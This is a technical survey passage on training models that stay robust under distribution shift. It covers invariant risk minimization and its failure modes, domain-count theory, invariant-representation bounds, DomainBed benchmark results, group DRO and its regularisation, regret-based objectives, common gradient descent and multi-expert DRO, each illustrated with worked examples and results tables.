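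Code the label and both clues as +1 or −1. Let the model output $\pm a$ when the clues agree, and $\pm b$ with the shadow's sign when they disagree. Under squared error, IRMv1's condition at a hospital where the marker has match rate $m$ is

$$(0.1+0.8m)\,a^2+(0.9-0.8m)\,b^2=(m-0.1)\,a+(0.9-m)\,b$$

A predictor that ignores the marker has $a=b$, and the best such predictor has $a=b=0.8$. But $a=0.956$, $b=0.294$ also satisfies the equation for every value of $m$ and has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 with a strong penalty selects it. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

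| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, marker 80% | Loss, marker 75% | Loss, marker 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strong penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the marker more than ERM does, and strengthening the penalty makes this worse. Adding hospitals doesn't rule out the bad solution, because the equation is linear in the match rate $m$, so a predictor that satisfies it at two match rates satisfies it at all of them. Extra hospitals help only if they lower the marker's average match rate to about 71% or less, where the invariant predictor has the lower training loss.

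However, the damage is to the model's confidence, so worst-group accuracy would not reveal it. All three predictors follow the shadow when the clues disagree, so each is right 90% of the time at every hospital. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Coloured MNIST with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

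Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute this failure to the design of IRM rather than to the approximation, although exact IRM picks the invariant predictor here. IRM enforces invariance only indirectly, through a separate condition on each domain, and they show that this fails when IRM considers only a restricted set of classifiers, as in IRMv1. They propose a different condition, MRI ("mirror reflected IRM"), whose practical version requires the average product of output and label to be equal in all domains. In the example that average is $(m-0.1)a+(0.9-m)b$, which is the same for every $m$ only if $a=b$, so the condition excludes the bad solution.

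Huh and Baidya tested both conditions on a Coloured MNIST variant in which shape matches the label 90% of the time. The new condition gave a test loss of 0.29 against IRMv1's 0.47, but the accuracies were almost equal, at 90% and 91%. How they enforced the condition affected accuracy more. IRMv1 had scored 52% with an ordinary penalty, and it reached 91% only with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training. The new condition also assumes that label frequencies are the same in every domain. On two photographic benchmarks, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

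Another weakness of exact invariance is that finite samples almost never satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which the strong-penalty version finds the invariant predictor, then changed the match rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The only remaining solution was to output zero for every input. A weaker penalty tolerates the noise, but they know of no principled way to choose its strength.

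### How many domains are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with some stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ unstable features, whose relation to it varies by domain. They assume unlimited data and features that are Gaussian within each label. When the input is a linear function of these features and there are more than $d_e$ training domains, every non-trivial linear solution to IRM's constraint uses only stable features, barring degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer domains, some solution also uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the invariant predictor, so it does better on IRM's objective.

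For example, suppose there is one stable feature, with mean 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and two unstable features. For ill patients, the unstable features have means 0.5 and 1.5 at hospital A, and 1.5 and 0.5 at hospital B, with the signs reversed for healthy patients. All variances are 1, and half the patients are ill. Neither unstable feature is invariant, but their sum is, because its mean at both hospitals is 2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones.

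A classifier that uses the stable feature and the sum of the two unstable features meets IRM's condition exactly. It is right 95.8% of the time at both training hospitals, compared with 84.1% for the stable feature alone. At a new hospital where the unstable features have means of −0.5 and −1.5 for ill patients, its accuracy is 28%. A third training hospital with means of 1.5 and 1.5 would have shown that the sum is unstable.

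This threshold is lower than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved. With five stable and five unstable features, six domains are enough instead of eight. But meeting the threshold is also necessary, which is a problem for photographs, where there may be hundreds of unstable features and seldom more than a handful of domains. IRM's success with only two domains on Coloured MNIST is consistent with the theorem, since colour is that dataset's only unstable feature.

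Arjovsky and colleagues had no guarantee for non-linear problems, and Rosenfeld and colleagues explain why one is hard to get. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training domains and ERM's rule everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data lie in the "near" region. With 500 unstable features and a suitably sized region, their bound implies that at most about one training example in six million falls outside it, so the flaw barely affects the training loss and penalty. In a test domain that is distant enough, nearly every example falls outside the region, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than nine times in ten.

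This proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies. The predictor also does no harm when the test data are a mixture of the training domains, because it uses stable features on those examples. The linear example likewise keeps its 95.8% on any mixture of A and B.

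### Matching features when label proportions differ

Methods such as DANN and CORAL have a problem that more domains can't solve. Arjovsky and colleagues had pointed out that matching the features' distribution forces errors when label frequencies differ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a general lower bound for binary labels. Let $D$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the labels differ between domains A and B by at least as much as the features do, then

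$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(D(y_A,y_B)-D(\Phi_A,\Phi_B)\big)^2$$

If 10% of patients are ill at A and 90% at B, the label distance is about 0.73. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates must then add up to at least 0.27. If training leaves a feature distance of 0.3, the bound falls to 0.09.

The true loss of accuracy is larger. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that with matched features the two hospitals' error rates add up to at least the difference in their label rates, here 0.8. If the classifier calls the same share $r$ of patients ill at each hospital, at least $|r-0.1|$ of its answers are wrong at A and at least $|r-0.9|$ at B. At least one hospital must therefore have an error rate of 40% or more, however clear the X-rays are. Zhao and Gordon were writing about fairness, where requiring a model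 to give positive predictions equally often to each demographic group imposes the same lower bound on error.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target set rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source set kept rising. The bound would predict this, although the experiment doesn't exclude other causes.

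*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) avoids the problem by matching features within each label. This matching is awkward in domain adaptation, where the target labels are unknown, but easy under subpopulation shift, where every training domain has labels.

### Which invariance fits which problem?

How the data arise determines whether to match features overall, match them within each label or keep the label's relation to them fixed. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which to do for one broad kind of shift. They assume that a hidden factor, such as the lighting in a room, affects the input but not the label. The factor and the label are correlated because they share a cause whose distribution varies between domains. Only three families of causal structure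 fit these assumptions, and each implies a different condition on the features that the hidden factor doesn't affect.

| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same across domains |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Eye disease, from a photograph of the retina | Distribution of features given the label |
| The features cause the label, and their own distribution varies | Disease, from medical tests that include its causes | Relation of label to features |
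| The features cause the label, and so does something else that varies | Helpfulness of a product review, from its text | Distribution of features |

The retina example comes from a screening system used at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. Disease damages blood vessels, and the damage looks the same at every clinic, so matching features within each label suits this problem. IRM does not suit it if the share of ill patients varies between clinics, because the same damage then implies different probabilities of disease at different clinics.

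Wang and Veitch confirm this in a simulation with two clues, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80–95% of the time in the four training domains and 10% in the test domain. They also vary the share of negative labels between 10% and 90% across the training domains. With this variation, IRMv1 fails to discard colour, and the outputs they report imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. When they reweight the examples so that both labels are equally common in every domain, IRMv1 almost entirely ignores colour and reaches 75%, the best possible accuracy for an invariant predictor.

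The same reweighting makes IRMv1 fail if shape causes the label. In their second simulation, the label frequencies vary across domains because the mix of shapes does. IRMv1 succeeds without reweighting, but after reweighting, shape matches the label about 61% of the time in two domains and 72% in the other two. The relation between shape and label is then no longer stable, and the model outputs zero for every input. Practitioners often balance classes as a routine step, but here it determines whether the method works.

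Choosing which invariance to train for requires causal knowledge that a designer may not have. Even the right invariance condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a representation can satisfy it and still use spurious features. In the product-review case, there may be no fixed predictor that works equally well everywhere, whatever the representation. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts have an invariant structure.

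### Tests on variants of Coloured MNIST

Choe, Ham and Park (2020) report more favourable results for IRMv1 in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They varied how much the colour–label correlation differed between two training domains while keeping its average fixed. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the correlations differed at all. It did better than chance once the rates at which colour matched label were five percentage points apart, and it approached a greyscale model's 70.6% accuracy as the gap grew.

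They then made shape unstable too by giving the two domains different amounts of label noise. With a difference of five points, IRMv1 still scored 70.4%. At ten points, where shape varied as much as colour, its accuracy fell to about chance, and at larger differences it shifted towards using colour. IRMv1 seems to rely on whichever feature varies less, even if that feature predicts less well in training. This helps when invariance is only approximate, but gives no protection when the spurious feature varies less.

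Choe and colleagues applied the design to text by ending each sentence in a sentiment dataset with either a full stop or an exclamation mark, where the choice of mark was correlated with the sentence's label. The correlation is reversed in the last column.

| Model | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| IRMv1 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 61.4 |
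| ERM on unaltered sentences | 58.7 | 65.8 | 61.5 |

IRMv1 removed almost all the influence of punctuation. But if the groups are the two training domains, ERM scores 13.5 points higher on the worse one and also does better on every mixture of the two.

### DomainBed

These tests used small models and artificial correlations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether specialised methods help on ordinary image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped invent IRM, built a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets, including Coloured MNIST, PACS and DomainNet. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

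They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The first used held-out examples from the training domains. The second left out each training domain in turn and measured accuracy on it. The third used examples from the test domain, which a practitioner wouldn't have, so it served as an upper reference. The table gives accuracy on the test domains for six of the nine algorithms.

| Algorithm | All datasets: chosen on training domains | All datasets: chosen by leaving a domain out | All datasets: chosen on test domain | Coloured MNIST: chosen on training domains | Coloured MNIST: chosen on test domain |
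|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| DANN within each label | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any selection rule. Their ERM also beat the best published averages on the four benchmarks they checked. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some rival methods might also benefit from these.

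IRM's advantage over ERM on Coloured MNIST depends on how models are selected. IRM beats ERM by nearly 12 points when models are selected using the test domain, but not at all when they are selected using the training domains. (These figures average over all three choices of held-out domain, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% in the original experiment.) The advantage probably disappears because models that use colour do better on the training domains, so selecting by accuracy there discards the models in which the penalty worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

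Even with test-domain selection, IRM's small average lead over ERM comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets it averages 1.8 points less than ERM. This may be because those datasets contain no unstable relation to remove. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, their domains change how the images look but probably not which label an image should have. A mismatch between method and causal structure is a weaker explanation. Wang and Veitch believe that most benchmark tasks suit matching within each label, yet the version of DANN that does this was no better than plain DANN with training-domain selection and only half a point better with test-domain selection.

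DomainBed tested domain generalisation, so its results don't show how these methods perform under subpopulation shift. Model selection is also easier in that setting, because every group is present in training and a designer who knows the groups can choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

### Later repairs

Lai and Wang (2024) modify the penalty further in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. They interpret IRMv1's squared gradient as a measure of how much the risk varies as the classifier changes, and replace it with a measure based on the gradient's absolute size. In image processing, the absolute version is better than the squared one at removing noise while keeping sharp edges. They also prove that a penalty of fixed strength can't in general minimise the worst risk over all possible domains, and that the strength has to change with the representation. In their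 proof, the right strength depends on domains that may be absent from training, so the proof alone doesn't show practitioners how to set it.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) also seeks invariant features, but by choosing which examples to label. When only some examples can be labelled, the usual strategy is to pick those on which the model is least certain. That fails when the model relies on a spurious feature, because it is then confidently wrong about the examples that would correct it, such as waterbirds on land. The paper's method instead averages the model's uncertainty over each source of data, such as a camera or a country, and labels examples from the sources with the highest averages. This gave higher worst-group accuracy than standard active learning. The sources need only be a rough guide to the true subpopulations, whereas IRM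 requires the domain of each training example.

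## How does a model learn to minimise its worst-group risk?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) doesn't require a designer to know which features are stable. The designer specifies a set of possible test distributions, and training minimises the risk on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal Q$ is the uncertainty set, and "sup" means the largest value over that set.

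### The uncertainty set

If $\mathcal Q$ contains only the training distribution, the formula describes ordinary training. Statisticians have often let $\mathcal Q$ be a ball, the set of all distributions within some distance of the training data. A ball requires no group labels, but Sagawa and colleagues note that a very small one only regularises the model, while a large one includes implausible distributions and can make the model too pessimistic.

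Group DRO's uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the known groups. On Waterbirds, three numbers specify any mixture of the four groups, yet the share of waterbirds on land can range from zero to 100%. The set therefore allows very large shifts, but only in a few directions that the designer has reason to worry about.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) proves that group DRO with equal-sized groups is a special case of a broader problem in which the uncertainty set depends on distances between data points. In the special case, the distances encode only whether two points belong to the same group.

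The worst mixture is always a single group. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so

$$\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

and putting all the weight on the worst group makes the two sides equal.

This argument holds only if the loss is an average over examples. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) makes the same point and describes a case with normalised covariances where the guarantee fails. The PovertyMap score is another exception, because the correlation in a mixture of urban and rural areas can be lower than in either group alone.

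### The algorithm

Group DRO has two sets of unknowns, the model's parameters $\theta$ and the group weights $q$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues update both at every step:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group.
2. Draw a training example from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
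4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Change the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 2.0 and 0.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After one round, in which each group's weight is updated once, the unnormalised weights are $0.5e^{0.2}=0.611$ and $0.5e^{0.05}=0.526$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.537 and 0.463. If the losses stayed fixed, the first group's weight would reach 0.82 after ten rounds. In practice, its loss falls as its weight rises, because the model takes larger steps on its examples. The weights can settle only when all groups that still have weight have the same loss.

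An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and used a gradual update instead, which also let them prove convergence. Their method takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

The guarantee concerns the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps. With $m$ groups, the expected gap between this average model's worst-group risk and the lowest achievable one is at most

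$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks, so for the networks in their experiments the evidence is empirical.

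Later work improves on this theory. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives bounds that hold with high probability and, when groups have different amounts of data, are tighter for the larger groups. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) replaces convexity with a weaker condition on the shape of the objective and applies its method to group DRO. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts worst-group training to private learning, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data.

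### Why regularisation matters

When Sagawa and colleagues first trained their networks to convergence with standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM. On CelebA and MultiNLI, as on Waterbirds, ERM fit the training data in every group but did poorly on the worst group at test time. It classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, against averages of 94.8% and 82.5%. Group DRO's results were similar.

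They then used two methods to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was to raise the penalty on the squared size of the parameters to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

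| Dataset | ERM, to convergence | ERM, strong penalty | Group DRO, strong penalty | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only one to three points below ERM's. A stronger penalty didn't help the language model on MultiNLI.

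Comparing group DRO with ERM at the same regularisation setting exaggerates group DRO's benefit, because regularisation makes ERM much worse on Waterbirds. The gap there is 63 points with the strong penalty, but a practitioner using ERM wouldn't choose that setting. Compared with the best ERM result in each row, group DRO's best result is still 26 points higher on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

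Regularisation matters because once a network fits every training example, group DRO can't lower any group's training loss further. Losses can't be negative, so if the average training loss is zero, every group's loss is zero, and the model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Nearly the same holds when the average loss is small. A group with share $q_g$ of the data contributes $q_gR_g$ to the average, so its training loss can't exceed the average divided by $q_g$. The smallest Waterbirds group is about 1.2% of the training data, so if the average training loss is 0.0001, that group's loss is at most 0.0086, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the right label. Group DRO may still shift its weights, but there is almost no training loss left to reduce.

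The remaining errors come from the generalisation gap, the difference between a group's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. This gap is larger for groups with few examples, and group DRO doesn't measure it. Strong regularisation reduces the gap, so lowering the worst group's training loss also lowers its loss on new examples. It also limits how closely the network can fit the training data, so the training objective affects which groups the network fits well. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group *training* accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO.

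Some of the gap remains even then. In the strongly penalised group DRO model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples, $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

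$\hat R_g$ is the group's average training loss, and $C$ is a constant to tune. The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and about 0.03 to the loss of the largest, which has around 3,500 images. When the adjusted losses are equal, the smallest group's training loss is therefore about 0.23 lower than the largest group's, which allows for its larger generalisation gap.

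This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds, though it lowered average accuracy somewhat, and by 1.1 points on CelebA, where the groups' gaps differed less. With $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. The adjustment affects training in group DRO by changing the groups' weights, but it would do nothing in ERM, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which parameters minimise it.

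Choosing the penalty, the stopping point and $C$ requires a validation set with group labels, and few such sets will be as well balanced as the one for Waterbirds.

### Could fixed weights do the same?

Group DRO trains on weighted data, so a simpler method might be importance weighting, which fixes the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed mixture of the groups gives the same model as group DRO if the loss is convex and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact. The model with the lowest worst-case risk across mixtures then also minimises the average loss on the mixture whose best model has the highest risk.

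However, the right weights depend on the solution. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, and two equal-sized groups have risks $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. The worst-group risk is lowest at $\theta=2/3$, where both risks equal $4/9$. Minimising a weighted average gives this solution only if the first group has a weight of $2/3$. Equal weights give $\theta=0.8$, which raises the first group's risk to 0.64. Weighting groups by size therefore does not minimise the worst-group risk, even in this simple convex problem.

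For non-convex losses, there may be no right weights. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two data points. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Three candidate models are enough to reproduce the effect:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in point 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
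| Specialist in point 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For any choice of weights, the compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one specialist has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so importance weighting never selects the compromise.

The two objectives therefore differ, but the algorithms may differ less. The result of Arjovsky and colleagues guarantees only that the robust solution is a stationary point for some mixture, where the gradient is zero. Słowik and Bottou (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* that this point can be a local maximum, in which case weighting the groups cannot reach it. But the usual DRO algorithms also take gradient steps on a weighted loss, and Słowik and Bottou show that an algorithm of this kind fails to find such points too. They also expect such points to be rare in large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly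 flat in most directions and curve upwards in the rest. They conclude that, in practice, an efficient DRO algorithm differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture.

If so, group DRO's advantage is that it finds the mixture during training. The usual fixed mixture samples every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues found that this did much better than ERM and slightly worse than group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI it did worse than ERM and seemed to overemphasise the rare group. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, reports a similar pattern with fixed weights that depend on group size and a tuned constant. On the worst group, these weights scored 86.9% against group DRO's 85.0% on Waterbirds, and 84.3% against 86.1% on CelebA. On MultiNLI they scored 64.8%, compared with 69.0% for ERM and 76.6% for group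 DRO.

According to Piratla, fixed weights keep pushing the model to fit a small group after it has learned those examples, whereas group DRO shifts weight to another group once that group's loss is higher. In these experiments, the adaptive weights clearly help on only one of the three datasets, where the groups that most need extra weight are apparently not the rarest.

### When one group is noisier than the others

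Equalising losses makes sense if every group can reach the same loss. If one group has unreliable labels or poor images, its loss stays high whatever the model does, and group DRO keeps giving it extra weight in training.

Suppose 20% of one group's binary labels are wrong at random, and the model is too simple to memorise them. Its cross-entropy loss on that group can't fall below about 0.50. Group DRO will give more weight to the noisy group as long as the other groups' losses are lower than that, and a loss of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of only 61% for the right label. The model could do far better on the clean groups, but lowering their losses further wouldn't improve the objective.

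Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested this with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO put all its weight on that group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their method, and the parameters it learned varied much more between runs.

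Słowik and Bottou describe the same problem with a group whose images come from bad cameras. Small gains on those images can require large losses on the other groups, until the model is about as bad for everyone. Even without noise, equalising performance can substantially lower accuracy for one group. In one of their examples, a linear classifier trained by ERM is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, compared with 83% and 82% under DRO. Whether a 24-point gain for one group justifies a 14-point loss for the other depends on the application.

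### Subtracting what each group could achieve

One remedy is to compare each group with its own best attainable risk. The difference is called regret, or excess risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big\{R_g(\theta)-R_g^*\big\},\qquad R_g^*=\min_{\theta'}R_g(\theta')$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to predict the value under squared error, and it can only predict 0.3 or 0.6.

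| Prediction | Risk on constant values | Risk on coin flips | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6, which lowers the risk on the coin flips by 0.03 and raises it on the constant values by 0.21. Almost all of the risk on the coin flips is noise that no prediction can remove. Regret is the risk minus this noise, and minimising the worst-group regret selects 0.3.

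Agarwal and Zhang also show that regret can choose badly. Suppose three models have these risks, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number:

| Model | Risk on group 1 | Risk on group 2 | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimising regret selects the second model, because its worst regret is smaller by $\epsilon$. But the third model is almost as good on group 1 and far better on group 2, so DRO's choice of the third seems right here. The regret criterion goes wrong because it compares every model with the first model's perfect score on group 1, which a model can achieve only by failing on group 2.

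The attainable risks are also hard to estimate. Słowik and Bottou suggest training a separate model for each group and subtracting that model's loss. For a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land, a separate model may do badly on new images because it has so few to learn from. Subtracting its loss would make the group's regret look smaller than it is. Training losses aren't a safe substitute, because a large network can reduce all of them to zero, which makes regret the same as ordinary loss.

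For squared error, negative reward is a correction that takes less computation. It subtracts the risk of always predicting zero, so it needs no separate models. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) compares it with regret. In the coin-flip example, the worst negative reward is 0.03 for the prediction 0.3 and 0.24 for the prediction 0.6, so this criterion also selects 0.3. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives a computational reason to prefer reward. If a designer uses knowledge of the test mixture to restrict the uncertainty set, minimising the worst regret can become NP-hard, while the reward version remains tractable.

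A high attainable loss can also be part of the injustice that a designer wants to correct. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups whose records contain different medical tests. It proves that if two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests, the best attainable loss for that group is no higher than for the other, provided its model can ignore the extra tests. The paper therefore uses excess loss, which is zero in any group when no available model could do better.

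This is a sensible target for training, but a hospital that records fewer tests will still serve its patients worse. Słowik and Bottou recommend checking first whether the attainable losses are acceptable. If they aren't, DRO can't help, because no shared model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. In that case, the remedy is better data or a better type of model.

### Training on the group that helps the others

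Piratla and colleagues change the choice of group instead of the measure of loss. In common gradient descent (CGD), the group that receives the most weight is the one whose gradient step would most reduce the average loss over all groups. To a first approximation, that is the group whose gradient has the largest total inner product with the other groups' gradients and its own. The practical version multiplies the weight of group $i$ at each step by

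$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_j\sqrt{\ell_i\ell_j}\,\cos(g_i,g_j)\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the group's loss and $g_i$ its gradient. If the gradients of different groups are at right angles, only the term $j=i$ remains. The factor is then $\exp(\eta\ell_i)$, which is the group DRO update.

Suppose three groups have equal losses and gradients pointing at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The cosines between each group's gradient and all three gradients sum to 2.37, 2.73 and 2.37, so CGD favours the middle group, because training on it also helps the other two. In a similar simulation by Piratla and colleagues, the best linear classifiers for three groups were 30 degrees apart, and the groups had 499, 499 and 2 training examples. Group DRO split its weight between the two outer groups, so the group with two examples got half. CGD trained mostly on the middle group and had a worst-group test loss of 0.59, against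 0.77 for group DRO. Favouring groups that help the others also protects CGD from label noise, because random errors in one group don't help the model predict labels in the others.

Piratla's thesis gives results on photographs and text. All the scores are percentages except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations.

| Task and measure | ERM | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 61.2 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
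| CelebA, worst group | 45.2 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 69.0 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| PovertyMap, worst area, countries in training | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PovertyMap, worst area, new countries | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Tumour images, average, new hospitals | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

Group DRO beats ERM by a wide margin on the first four tasks and does slightly worse on the last four. Piratla suggests that uneven label quality explains the satellite results. The people who labelled FMoW probably knew some regions better than others, and the quality of PovertyMap's wealth data varies between countries. He didn't measure the label noise to test this, and several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

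Another, simpler explanation for the FMoW result is that group DRO minimised the loss in the worst of eleven training years, while the score is for the worst of five regions. Reducing the loss in the worst year needn't improve accuracy in Africa. The last two rows test domain generalisation, which group DRO's guarantee doesn't cover. PovertyMap's known countries are therefore the closest of the four to a real test of subpopulation shift, and the gap of 0.03 there is well within the variation between runs.

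Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD finds a stationary point of the average of the group losses, even without convexity. They don't prove a guarantee for the worst group. Training with equal weights also targets this average, so CGD's gains on the worst group must come from which of many possible solutions it reaches. In their experiments with coloured and rotated digits, every method reduced the training loss to zero, yet worst-group accuracy on the rotated digits was 85.0% for CGD and 80.6% for group DRO. The order in which a network learns from its groups can affect how it classifies new examples, and this effect can't be seen from the training objective alone.

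### Several classifiers instead of one

Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace some of group DRO's limits to its single classifier, which has to suit groups with different best decision rules. Their method, MEDRO, has one output head per group on top of shared features. With $R_{i,j}$ as the risk of head $i$ on group $j$, it minimises

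$$\sum_iR_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta)$$

The sum trains each head on its own group. The maximum covers all $m^2$ pairs of heads and groups, so each head must also perform tolerably on the other groups, in case the model applies the wrong head. With four groups, there are 16 risks to compare instead of four.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% with group DRO to 89.4% on CelebA, and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell one to two points on each dataset. The Waterbirds gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

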